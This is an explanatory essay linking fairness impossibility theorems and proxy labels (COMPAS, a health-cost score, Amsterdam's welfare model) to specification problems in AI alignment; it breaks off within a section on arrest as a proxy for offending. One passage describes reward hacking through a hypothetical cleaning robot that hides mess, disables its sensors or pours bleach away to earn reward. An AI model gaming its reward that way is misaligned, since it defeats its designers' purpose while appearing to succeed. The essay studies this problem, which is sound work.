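# Fairness Impossibility Theorems and Proxy Failures as a Specification Problem

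## What a risk score predicts, and what a specification problem is

US health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The model did well at predicting cost, the task its developers gave it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people, call this fault label choice bias, meaning unfairness that arises because a model predicts the wrong variable, even if it predicts that variable accurately. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have collected many cases of systems that scored well on a stated objective but failed at the intended one. They call this a specification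 problem. The two descriptions sound similar, but the fields developed with different examples, mathematics and, for the most part, researchers.

### From past records to a decision

A risk score is a number that ranks people by how likely some event is, or how large some quantity is likely to be, for each of them. Courts, banks and hospitals use such scores. To build one for a court, developers start with records of past defendants whose later history is known. From each record they take features, which are facts a court would know when it decides, such as age, prior convictions and employment. They also take a target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome they train the model to predict, such as whether police arrested the person again within two years.

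A fitting procedure then searches for the function f that makes the average of loss(f(x), y) over the past cases as small as possible, where x is a person's features, y is the target variable, and the loss is a penalty that grows with the gap between prediction and record. If y is a yes or a no, then under the usual penalties the best f gives, for each set of features, the share of people with those features for whom y is yes. The only outcome used in this calculation is y. If y records arrests, more data and a better model bring f closer to the chance of an arrest, and closer to the chance of a crime only to the extent that arrests track crimes.

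Once a risk score is computed, people choose a threshold above which a person counts as high risk and attach a decision to it, such as whether to grant bail or offer a place in a treatment program.

The commercial score COMPAS has the same visible parts, though its maker, Northpointe, does not publish the calculation. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* that COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records, to produce a score of up to 10. Its creators' benchmark was whether a person faced new charges within two years. Broward County, Florida, used the scores in setting bond amounts, and judges in Wisconsin saw them at sentencing. Tim Brennan, a founder of the company, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The decision a score is used for can therefore change while its target variable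 stays the same.

Most judges care about new charges only because they want to know whether the defendant will offend again, and no record contains that information. Social scientists use the word "construct" for something they want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as offending or health need. A proxy is a measurable variable used in its place, as arrest is for offending and cost is for health need. The target variable of a risk score is very often a proxy.

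A proxy for reoffending can be wrong in several ways. Records treat a burglar who is never caught as someone who did not reoffend, and a person arrested by mistake as someone who did. The proxy can also be too broad. ProPublica counted new crimes of every kind, including offenses as minor as driving with an expired license, which a judge would hardly consider when asking whether someone is dangerous. A score can also be low for someone who is dangerous. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains colleagues in evidence-based sentencing, said that a man who had molested a child every day for a year might still be rated low risk because he probably has a job. Such a score could be right about the chance of new charges but give the court little help in judging how dangerous the man is.

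### Counting errors among 100 people

Suppose a court scores 100 defendants, flags 25 as high risk, and checks two years later which of the 100 the police have arrested again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 18 true positives | 7 false positives | 25 |
| Not flagged | 12 false negatives | 63 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A true positive is a person who was flagged and later arrested, and a false positive is one who was flagged but not later arrested. A false negative is a person who was not flagged but was later arrested, and a true negative is one who was neither flagged nor later arrested. The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 30%.

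The other rates use different denominators. Of the 70 people with no new arrest, the score flagged 7, so the false positive rate is 10%. It missed 12 of the 30 who did have one, a false negative rate of 40%. Of the 25 people it flagged, 18 had a new arrest, or 72%. A lower threshold would flag more people, which tends to reduce false negatives and add false positives. It would not change the base rate, which describes the people and not the score.

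All these figures concern arrests. Suppose that all 30 people arrested had reoffended, but that 10 of the 63 true negatives also committed crimes that the police never recorded. Then 40 people reoffended, the score missed 22 of them, and the false negative rate for offending is 55%. A court with only the records would still compute 40%, because those 10 people have the same recorded outcome as the other 53. An audit that checks a score against its own target variable cannot find this kind of error.

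### Stating an objective

A specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective so that a system which meets it does what its designers intended. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this using a true goal G, which assigns a value to each possible state of a system, and a proxy M. The person in charge, called the regulator, does not know enough to act on G and so accepts only states where M reaches some threshold c. A hospital does this when it enrolls every patient above a cut-off on predicted cost, with health need as G and predicted cost as M.

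Not every machine learning failure is a specification problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an agenda from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, so that pursuing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A designer may also know the right objective, or have a way to evaluate it, but find it impractical to check often, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain. Finally, a system can have the right objective and still fail because its data is poor or its model is too simple for the task.

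The health score fits the first description best, because more patient records would have produced only a better forecast of cost. It partly fits the second as well, since a doctor can judge a patient's need by examining the patient, but nobody can examine everyone, and the bills are already on file. Amodei and colleagues also argued against blaming wrong objectives on the incompetence of individual designers. They thought it more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, and a construct that nobody can observe is surely one such cause.

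Most of the alignment literature states the problem in terms of reward, a term from reinforcement learning. To train a model that produces risk scores, developers supply the right answer for each past case. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead takes actions in an environment, such as a video game or an office, and a formula chosen by the designers turns what happens into a number. This number is called the reward, though the term doesn't imply that the agent feels pleasure. Training makes the agent take actions that led to more reward more often.

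Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward developers train a system on and the outcome they want. Reward hacking is behavior that earns high reward without achieving that outcome. Amodei and colleagues illustrated both with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for detecting no mess, it can disable its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make new messes to clean.

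Like the target variable in a risk score, the reward is the only trace of the designers' purpose that enters the training. The cases differ in at least one respect, because a robot can act on the very thing its sensors measure, while a risk score produces a number and leaves the acting to people. The health score only gave recommendations to human users, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that such systems "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", giving speech systems as their example.

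### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists had described the trouble with proxies decades earlier. The British economist Charles Goodhart did so in a 1975 paper, first given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney and reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984). He was writing about the system for managing money and credit that the British monetary authorities had adopted in 1971, and he called the experience of running it troublesome and at times unhappy. At the time, central banks guided policy by measures of the money supply that had moved closely with incomes and prices, but the relation often broke down once a bank began to rely on it. Goodhart observed that a pattern economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better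 known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that he arguably did so first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples from public programs, contractors in Texarkana whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to the test. Campbell was also wary of crime statistics, because for many crimes a change in the rate reflects police activity more than criminal activity. The same caution applies to a risk score that predicts arrests.

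The best-known wording came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's comment on the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Amodei and colleagues used a close variant and listed the law among the sources of reward hacking. In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot's success correlates with how much bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

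Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it blurs a distinction that matters for the health score, between a proxy that fails once people act on it and one that was poor from the start. Goodhart described a relation that held until someone tried to use it for control, and Campbell described people who cheat. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) stays close to that idea. In its account, the training data are clean, and the prediction goes wrong because people later manipulate the features that the model uses. Cost can mislead about need without any manipulation. The gap between Black and white patients' spending was in the records before the developers fitted a model to them. Whether Goodhart's law covers a proxy that was poor from the start depends on how loosely one reads it, and the popular wording encourages a loose reading.

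Not every proxy fails when it is optimized. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) points to formal work that separates cases where optimizing a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm. Goodhart's law is an adage about a tendency, and it doesn't predict which proxies will fail.

### Two research communities and the year 2016

Researchers in this area fall largely into two communities. AI safety research centers on alignment, robustness and loss of control, and it owes much to philosophical arguments about the risks of machines more capable than people. AI ethics research centers on fairness, accountability and harms that deployed systems already cause, and it draws on critical theory and the social study of technology. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that more than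 80% of collaborations stay inside one community or the other. They also write that safety researchers often attribute failures to a misspecified objective, while ethics researchers tend to see a social and technical system that reproduces old inequities at scale, and ask whose interests the objective represents. Both explanations apply to the health score. Cost was the wrong objective, and unequal spending made it wrong for Black patients in particular.

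Founding texts on algorithmic fairness and AI safety appeared within months of each other. On May 23, 2016, Angwin and colleagues published an investigation of COMPAS, reporting that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June. The first impossibility papers appeared in September and October, proving that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once when base rates differ, except in special cases.

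*Concrete Problems* supports work on fairness in its introduction but sets the topic aside to focus on accidents, which it calls "another class of problem". Near the end, the paper lists fairness again, this time among topics that are closely related to accidents or overlap with them. It expects a fruitful intersection but does not say where the overlap lies. A score that meets its stated objective but fails the people it was meant to serve seems like a good candidate.

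Do the health score and the robot that pours bleach down the drain have the same fault, or do their faults only look similar? If they are the same, why did so few people in either community say so?

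## Why the main fairness criteria cannot all hold at once

In the 2016 argument over COMPAS, both sides took new arrests as the outcome to predict, but they disagreed about whether the score predicted them equally well for Black and white defendants. Each side used a sensible test and sound figures, yet they reached opposite conclusions. The impossibility papers of that autumn proved that almost no score could have passed both tests.

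### Two tests of one score

ProPublica's reporters counted COMPAS scores of 5 and above as higher risk and compared them with new arrests. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) gives the counts. Of 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 44.9%. Of 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest, it had rated 349 as higher risk, or 23.5%. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated lower risk, was higher for white defendants, at 47.7% compared with 28.0% for Black defendants.

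COMPAS's defenders looked instead at what a score meant to the judge who read it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova 2017) separates two of their replies, which accounts of the dispute often merge. Northpointe, the developer, showed that the same share of Black and white defendants above the cutoff were arrested again. Anthony Flores and two co-authors showed that, at each score, Black and white defendants had about the same chance of a new arrest.

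The tests correspond to different criteria. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in a group.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Share with the outcome among people with the same score s | P(outcome, given score s) |
| Predictive parity | Share with the outcome among flagged people, or positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) |
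| Error-rate balance | False positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) | FP / (FP + TN) and FN / (FN + TP) |
| Statistical parity | Share of people flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone |

Strict calibration also requires that the share of people with a given score who have the predicted outcome equal the probability assigned to that score. COMPAS assigns no probability to a score of 8, so the test for COMPAS was only whether that share was the same across groups.

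Chouldechova reran the tests on ProPublica's data for 6,150 Black and white defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it met predictive parity when "high risk" meant scoring above a cutoff of 4 or higher. It failed error-rate balance at every cutoff, including 7, which some critics of ProPublica had preferred. Criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge reduced that ratio to 1.7.

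### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova explained the pattern with an equation that follows from a few steps of counting. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The number of people with the outcome is pN. The score misses a share FNR of them, so it has pN × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
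3. The number of people without the outcome is (1 − p)N. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by this number, and N cancels.

The result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors match and the first does not, so the false positive rates must differ. Here are two groups of 1,000, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each:

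| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 250 |
| True positives | 300 | 150 |
| People flagged | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

In both groups, the same share of flagged people have the outcome, and the score misses the same share of the people who have it. Yet people without the outcome are three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. This happens because group A has more flags, and therefore more wrong ones, spread over fewer people without the outcome.

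In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. Entering those base rates and ProPublica's error rates into the equation gives a PPV of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The flags were roughly equally reliable for both groups, but the error rates were unequal because the base rates differed.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up either equal PPV or equal false negative rates. If it lowers group A's false positive rate to 13.3% and keeps the PPV at 0.6, group A's false negative rate rises to 80%, and the score misses 400 of the 500 people with the outcome. Or the court could leave group A alone and flag 200 more people in group B who don't have the outcome. Both false positive rates would then be 40%, but only a third of the flags in group B would be correct. For COMPAS, Chouldechova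 calculated that Black defendants' false positive rate could match white defendants' at an equal PPV only if Black defendants' false negative rate rose to around 70%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each group.

The one exception the equation allows is when no flag is ever wrong. The PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

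### The proof for scores without a cutoff

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has chosen a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability between 0 and 1. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get the score v, a share v has the outcome.
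- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend error-rate balance to scores that nobody has cut in two.

If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. For example, if 50 people have a score of 0.2, calibration means that 10 of them have the outcome, and their 50 scores also add up to 10. The same is true at every other score, so the whole group's scores add up to the number of people in it with the outcome.

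Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The first make up a share 1 − p of the group and the second a share p, so

x(1 − p) + yp = p

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the same pair of values must solve this equation for both base rates. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). When the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so both groups can have the same x only if 1 − y is zero, which means y = 1 and x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so these averages mean that everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

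Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 25%, and people without the outcome have an average score of 0.2 in both groups. Calibration then requires people with the outcome to have an average score of 0.8 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

All three conditions can hold in two cases, when prediction is perfect and when the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, both groups have the same line, and any point on it satisfies the conditions. For example, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three, though it can't tell people apart. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's own estimates as well as to software.

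As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem*, researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and shown that they could not all hold together. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) studied which combinations remain possible. Among six common measures, they found 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, that can hold at once but allow no further measure.

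### How much room near-equality leaves

Few courts or banks would insist that error rates match exactly, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a second theorem that covers approximate matches. If their fairness conditions hold to within a small error, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect, and "nearly" becomes exact as the error shrinks to zero. The theorem doesn't settle how far base rates could differ, or how imperfect the prediction could be, at a tolerance people might accept, such as five percentage points.

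Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found many ways for two groups to have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and, for every pair of base rates, counted the combinations that kept the groups within a set tolerance of each other on all three measures. They counted 3,640 with no tolerance, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they write that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

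They derived a formula for FPR, FNR and overall accuracy, a set that is easier to analyze. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that remain possible is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². For example, with a tolerance of five percentage points and a base-rate difference of 20 points, 75% of the combinations remain possible.

Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets with 16 prediction tasks, including Ukrainian school exams, loan defaults in Taiwan and US census data. (A later paper citing the study says there were 18 datasets.) For each task, an optimization program searched for a set of people to select so that all three rates roughly matched across groups, with at least 30% of the selections wrong. It often succeeded. For travel time to work in New York, where base rates differed by as much as 21 points between racial groups, it found fair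 selections whenever it had to pick between 5% and 55% of people. It failed in other cases. On the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students, it found no fair selection of any size. The search was harder when base rates were far from 50% and when people were grouped by both race and sex.

The program had access to everyone's outcome when it made its selections, so the experiment shows that fair selections exist in these data, but not that a model could find them from the features alone. A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large ratio. If a model keeps the PPV at 0.6 for the two groups in the table but flags so few people that the FNR is 90% in both, the false positive rates are 6.7% and 2.2%. These are within five points of each other, but people without the outcome are three times as likely to be flagged in group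 A as in group B.

### Whether fairness requires equal false positive rates

The philosopher Long accepts the mathematics but denies that it creates a dilemma, because he thinks fairness does not require equal false positive rates. In one of his examples, a teacher grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is right 80% of the time in both sections. However, among students who deserved an A, 10% in section 1 and 40% in section 2 get a B. The teacher applied the same standard to every paper, and a B was equally likely to be a mistake in either section, even though a wronged student in section 2 might complain that the grading was biased against that section.

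Long also points out that if a score is calibrated and the base rates differ, equalizing false positive rates requires different cutoffs. A court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who are equally likely to have a new arrest. The same requirement would work against Black applicants if the score decided who receives a cash payment meant for people at high risk of arrest, because they would face a higher cutoff and so receive fewer payments.

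This seems right as an account of even-handed procedure, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless. Chouldechova considered a court that gives defendants rated high-risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the difference between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If those two sentences are 12 months apart, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Long does allow different cutoffs when mistakes do more harm to one group, and he thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. But he justifies the different cutoffs by the harm, not by the false positive rate.

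In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) propose keeping conflicting criteria as joint objectives, since each expresses what some people mean by fairness.

### Impossibility results from 2026

Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues each ruled out a particular combination of criteria. The Pokémon theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola shows that whenever two groups satisfy every criterion on a finite list, they fail another criterion that is not on it. The theorem assumes that the groups' features have different distributions and that each criterion compares the groups' averages of some function of those features. A characteristic kernel represents each distribution as a point in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions, with different points for different distributions. The difference between the groups is an arrow from one point to the other. Each criterion is a direction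 in the same space, and the groups satisfy it when that direction is at a right angle to the arrow. If they satisfy every criterion on the list, the arrow's own direction is not on the list, and they fail the criterion that points that way. Adding that criterion to the list does not help, because the theorem applies to the longer list too. The result does not depend on base rates, so it holds even when they are equal.

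The theorem applies so widely partly because it defines a fairness criterion very broadly. If the features include height and men in the data are taller on average than women, "equal average height" is a criterion, and it fails. No finite checklist can certify that the groups' data are identical, but most people who ask for a fair score want less than that. Matsui Smola and Smola note that a finite list can be enough if someone limits in advance which kinds of comparison count.

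Their bound on approximate fairness is more useful in practice. For a yes-or-no decision, let the signal be the share flagged among people with the outcome minus the share flagged among people without it. Then

signal × gap in base rates ≤ gap in share flagged + larger gap in error rates

For COMPAS at ProPublica's cutoff, the signal was about 0.29 among white defendants and the base rates differed by 12 points, so the gaps in the share flagged and in error rates had to add up to at least 3.5 points. The actual gaps were about 24 and 21 points, respectively. An equally informative rule might therefore have had much smaller gaps of both kinds, but the reliability of its flags would have differed more between the groups, because the bound leaves out predictive parity.

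*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) studies a single measure rather than a conflict between criteria. The measure is the ratio of a decision rule's average loss outside a subgroup to its average loss inside it, where loss can mean errors, delays or anything else unwanted. Suppose one group's outcomes are so hard to predict that even the best rule must err on 20% of them, but it could err on only 5% of everyone else. If error rates must be equal, the overall error is at least 20%, because the rule can only reach equality by doing worse for the easier group. Than proves a bound of this form for any nonnegative loss, and proves the same bound when the difficulty comes from a model too simple to capture the subgroup's pattern.

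Than proves a further theorem about finite data. For every learning method, there is some yes-or-no task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4, even though a perfect rule exists and the records have no errors. The ratio's denominator has a minimum value to avoid division by nearly zero. Than concludes that clean data cannot guarantee fairness, but the bound only weakly supports this, because equal treatment means a ratio of 1, which is also above 1/4. The other theorems support their conclusions more strongly, though they don't show how large the effect is in any real system.

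All these results treat people's behavior as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets it respond to the classifier. In the model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and complying has a personal cost. An algorithm receives a noisy signal of what the person did and gives a favorable or unfavorable decision. The stakes, r, are how much better off a person is with the favorable decision. Complying raises the chance of that decision from the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), so a person complies when the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR). The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the stakes, which an institution can change.

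This lets an institution create equal base rates, one of the exceptions in the 2016 theorems. The institution first adds some randomness to its decisions so that error rates match, then adjusts the stakes until both groups comply equally often. In one example, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply without any incentive. If the favorable decision gives X no extra benefit and Y a large enough one, both comply at 50%, and error-rate balance and predictive parity hold together. But the same decision then has different consequences depending on a person's group.

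Equal stakes are sometimes enough, depending on how costs are spread within each group. In another of Penn and Patty's examples, giving everyone the same strong incentive brings both groups to 84% compliance. In a third, equal stakes work only if the institution penalizes compliance, which lowers both groups to 16%. The model doesn't apply where the behavior has already happened or cannot change, as with past crimes or a medical diagnosis.

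### Amsterdam's choice

Amsterdam had to choose among these criteria when it built Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city released code and results to journalists, who published their analysis in 2025. When the reporters first contacted the city in 2023, it was confident that it had designed a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

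The model scored applications on 15 features, none of which was gender or ethnic background, and flagged those above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports compared the original version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
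| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data needed investigation. Because these rates differ, the impossibility results apply.

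The city chose to equalize wrong flags as a share of all applicants in each group, which it saw as spreading the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered wrong flags as a share of all flags to be more about efficiency than harm to vulnerable groups. The measure it chose is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which divides wrong flags by only the applicants who should not be flagged. If wrong flags had made up 13.7% of both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch applicants.

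To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom caseworkers had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among the remaining applicants. On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference also grew. The theorems rule out closing every gap completely, but they allow several to shrink at once, for example with a more accurate model, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the result when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

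From June to August 2023 the city tried the new version on live applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but they found barely more problems than the old process had. The city shelved the project that November. No impossibility theorem predicts such a reversal, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish its cause. One known weakness was that caseworkers had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, but flagged only about 7% of people on welfare in their ordinary work.

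### The label behind every theorem

Every figure in the Amsterdam table counts a flag as correct if a caseworker judged that the application deserved investigation, and as wrong otherwise. The city admitted that this judgment was partly subjective. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, some wrong flags appear in the table as correct.

The theorems take the label as given. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their results hold for any set of labels, regardless of where they came from, and Penn and Patty assume that the label is the behavior itself. Chouldechova lists as a key limitation that her data record arrests rather than reoffending, the outcome of interest. Her equation holds for arrests and would also hold for reoffending if anyone could count it, but a score that meets a fairness criterion for one outcome can fail it for the other.

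Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people reoffend at the same rate, with 500 reoffenders in each. Police arrest all 500 in the first group but only 250 in the second, and they arrest nobody by mistake. The recorded base rates are therefore 50% and 25%, as in the earlier table. Suppose also that a score predicts arrests perfectly. Measured against arrests, it satisfies calibration, predictive parity and error-rate balance all at once, under the exception for perfect prediction. Measured against actual offending, its false negative rate is zero in the first group and 50% in the second.

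## How a concept such as crime or need becomes a variable

The impossibility theorems hold for any label, so they cannot show whether arrest is a good label for crime. Psychologists and political scientists have worked on such questions for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or ideology directly either. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the methods of these fields to algorithmic fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms in the fairness literature come directly from a mismatch between a construct and the variable that stands in for it. In their view, computer scientists often overlook this mismatch because they treat the two as the same thing.

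### From a construct to a record

Measuring something unobservable takes four steps. Socioeconomic status can serve as the example.

1. Name the construct and say what it means. Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position in relation to others.
2. Choose an operationalization, which is a way of getting a number for the construct from things that people can observe. The simplest choice here is income.
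3. State the assumed link between the construct and the number.
4. Test the link before anyone relies on the number.

The link between a concept and its variable can seem too obvious to write down. Anyone who uses recorded income as a measure of status assumes that status equals income and that the recorded income is correct. The first assumption is wrong for an artist with great wealth and a low income. The second was wrong for some claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a one-month window, which began when the person applied. Human Rights Watch reported that someone with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on March 30 and April 29, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so receive too little benefit.

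Errors in a record do not always cancel out. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by a larger amount, so averaging many profiles would still exaggerate the height difference between men and women.

The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Because this definition equates recidivism with arrest, it leaves no way to test how well arrests measure recidivism.

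### Ways a measure can fail

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure's reliability and seven kinds of validity, each of which is a matter of degree. Several of their examples come from value-added models, which many US school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores.

| What to check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
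| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Hardly anyone would believe that Clifford improved that much in a year. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrest records omit crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
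| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid measuring something else? | The predicted cost of care partly measured patients' access to care. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | People of low status tend to have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes do not. |
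| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models that act as judges of other models' output.

Some of these checks can be falsely reassuring. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other tools trained on arrests, but this agreement would not reveal a fault that all the tools share.

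Consequential validity overlaps substantially with Campbell's law, since both concern the effects of using a measure. A measure can lack content validity, however, before anyone uses it. Distinguishing the two types of validity therefore separates faults in the measure itself from faults that arise through its use, which the popular wording of Goodhart's law blurs.

Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as a construct too, one whose meaning people dispute. On this view, error-rate balance and predictive parity measure different ideas of fairness, and the argument over COMPAS was about values, though both sides argued in statistical terms. That seems right, but agreeing on values would not have fixed the arrest data that both sides used.

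### Arrest as a proxy for offending

A label such as "arrest" can combine very different events. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) describes a data scientist who wants to predict violent felonies but has few of them in the data. Adding petty offenses such as loitering and low-level drug possession seems to improve the model, but these are far more numerous, so the model mostly learns to predict them. If petty offenses correlate with race in the records and violent felonies do not, the model will now discriminate by race. The paper classifies this as "misspecification". Statisticians commonly use the word for a model with the wrong mathematical form or inputs, and the paper extends it to a wrong target variable or loss function. This broader meaning is close to what alignment researchers mean by a misspecified objective.

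Several recent evaluations of risk scores count only arrests for violent crimes. Police have less discretion over these arrests, and the racial mix of the people they arrest roughly matches what victims report. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined how good this proxy is. They calculated how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

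| Offense | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

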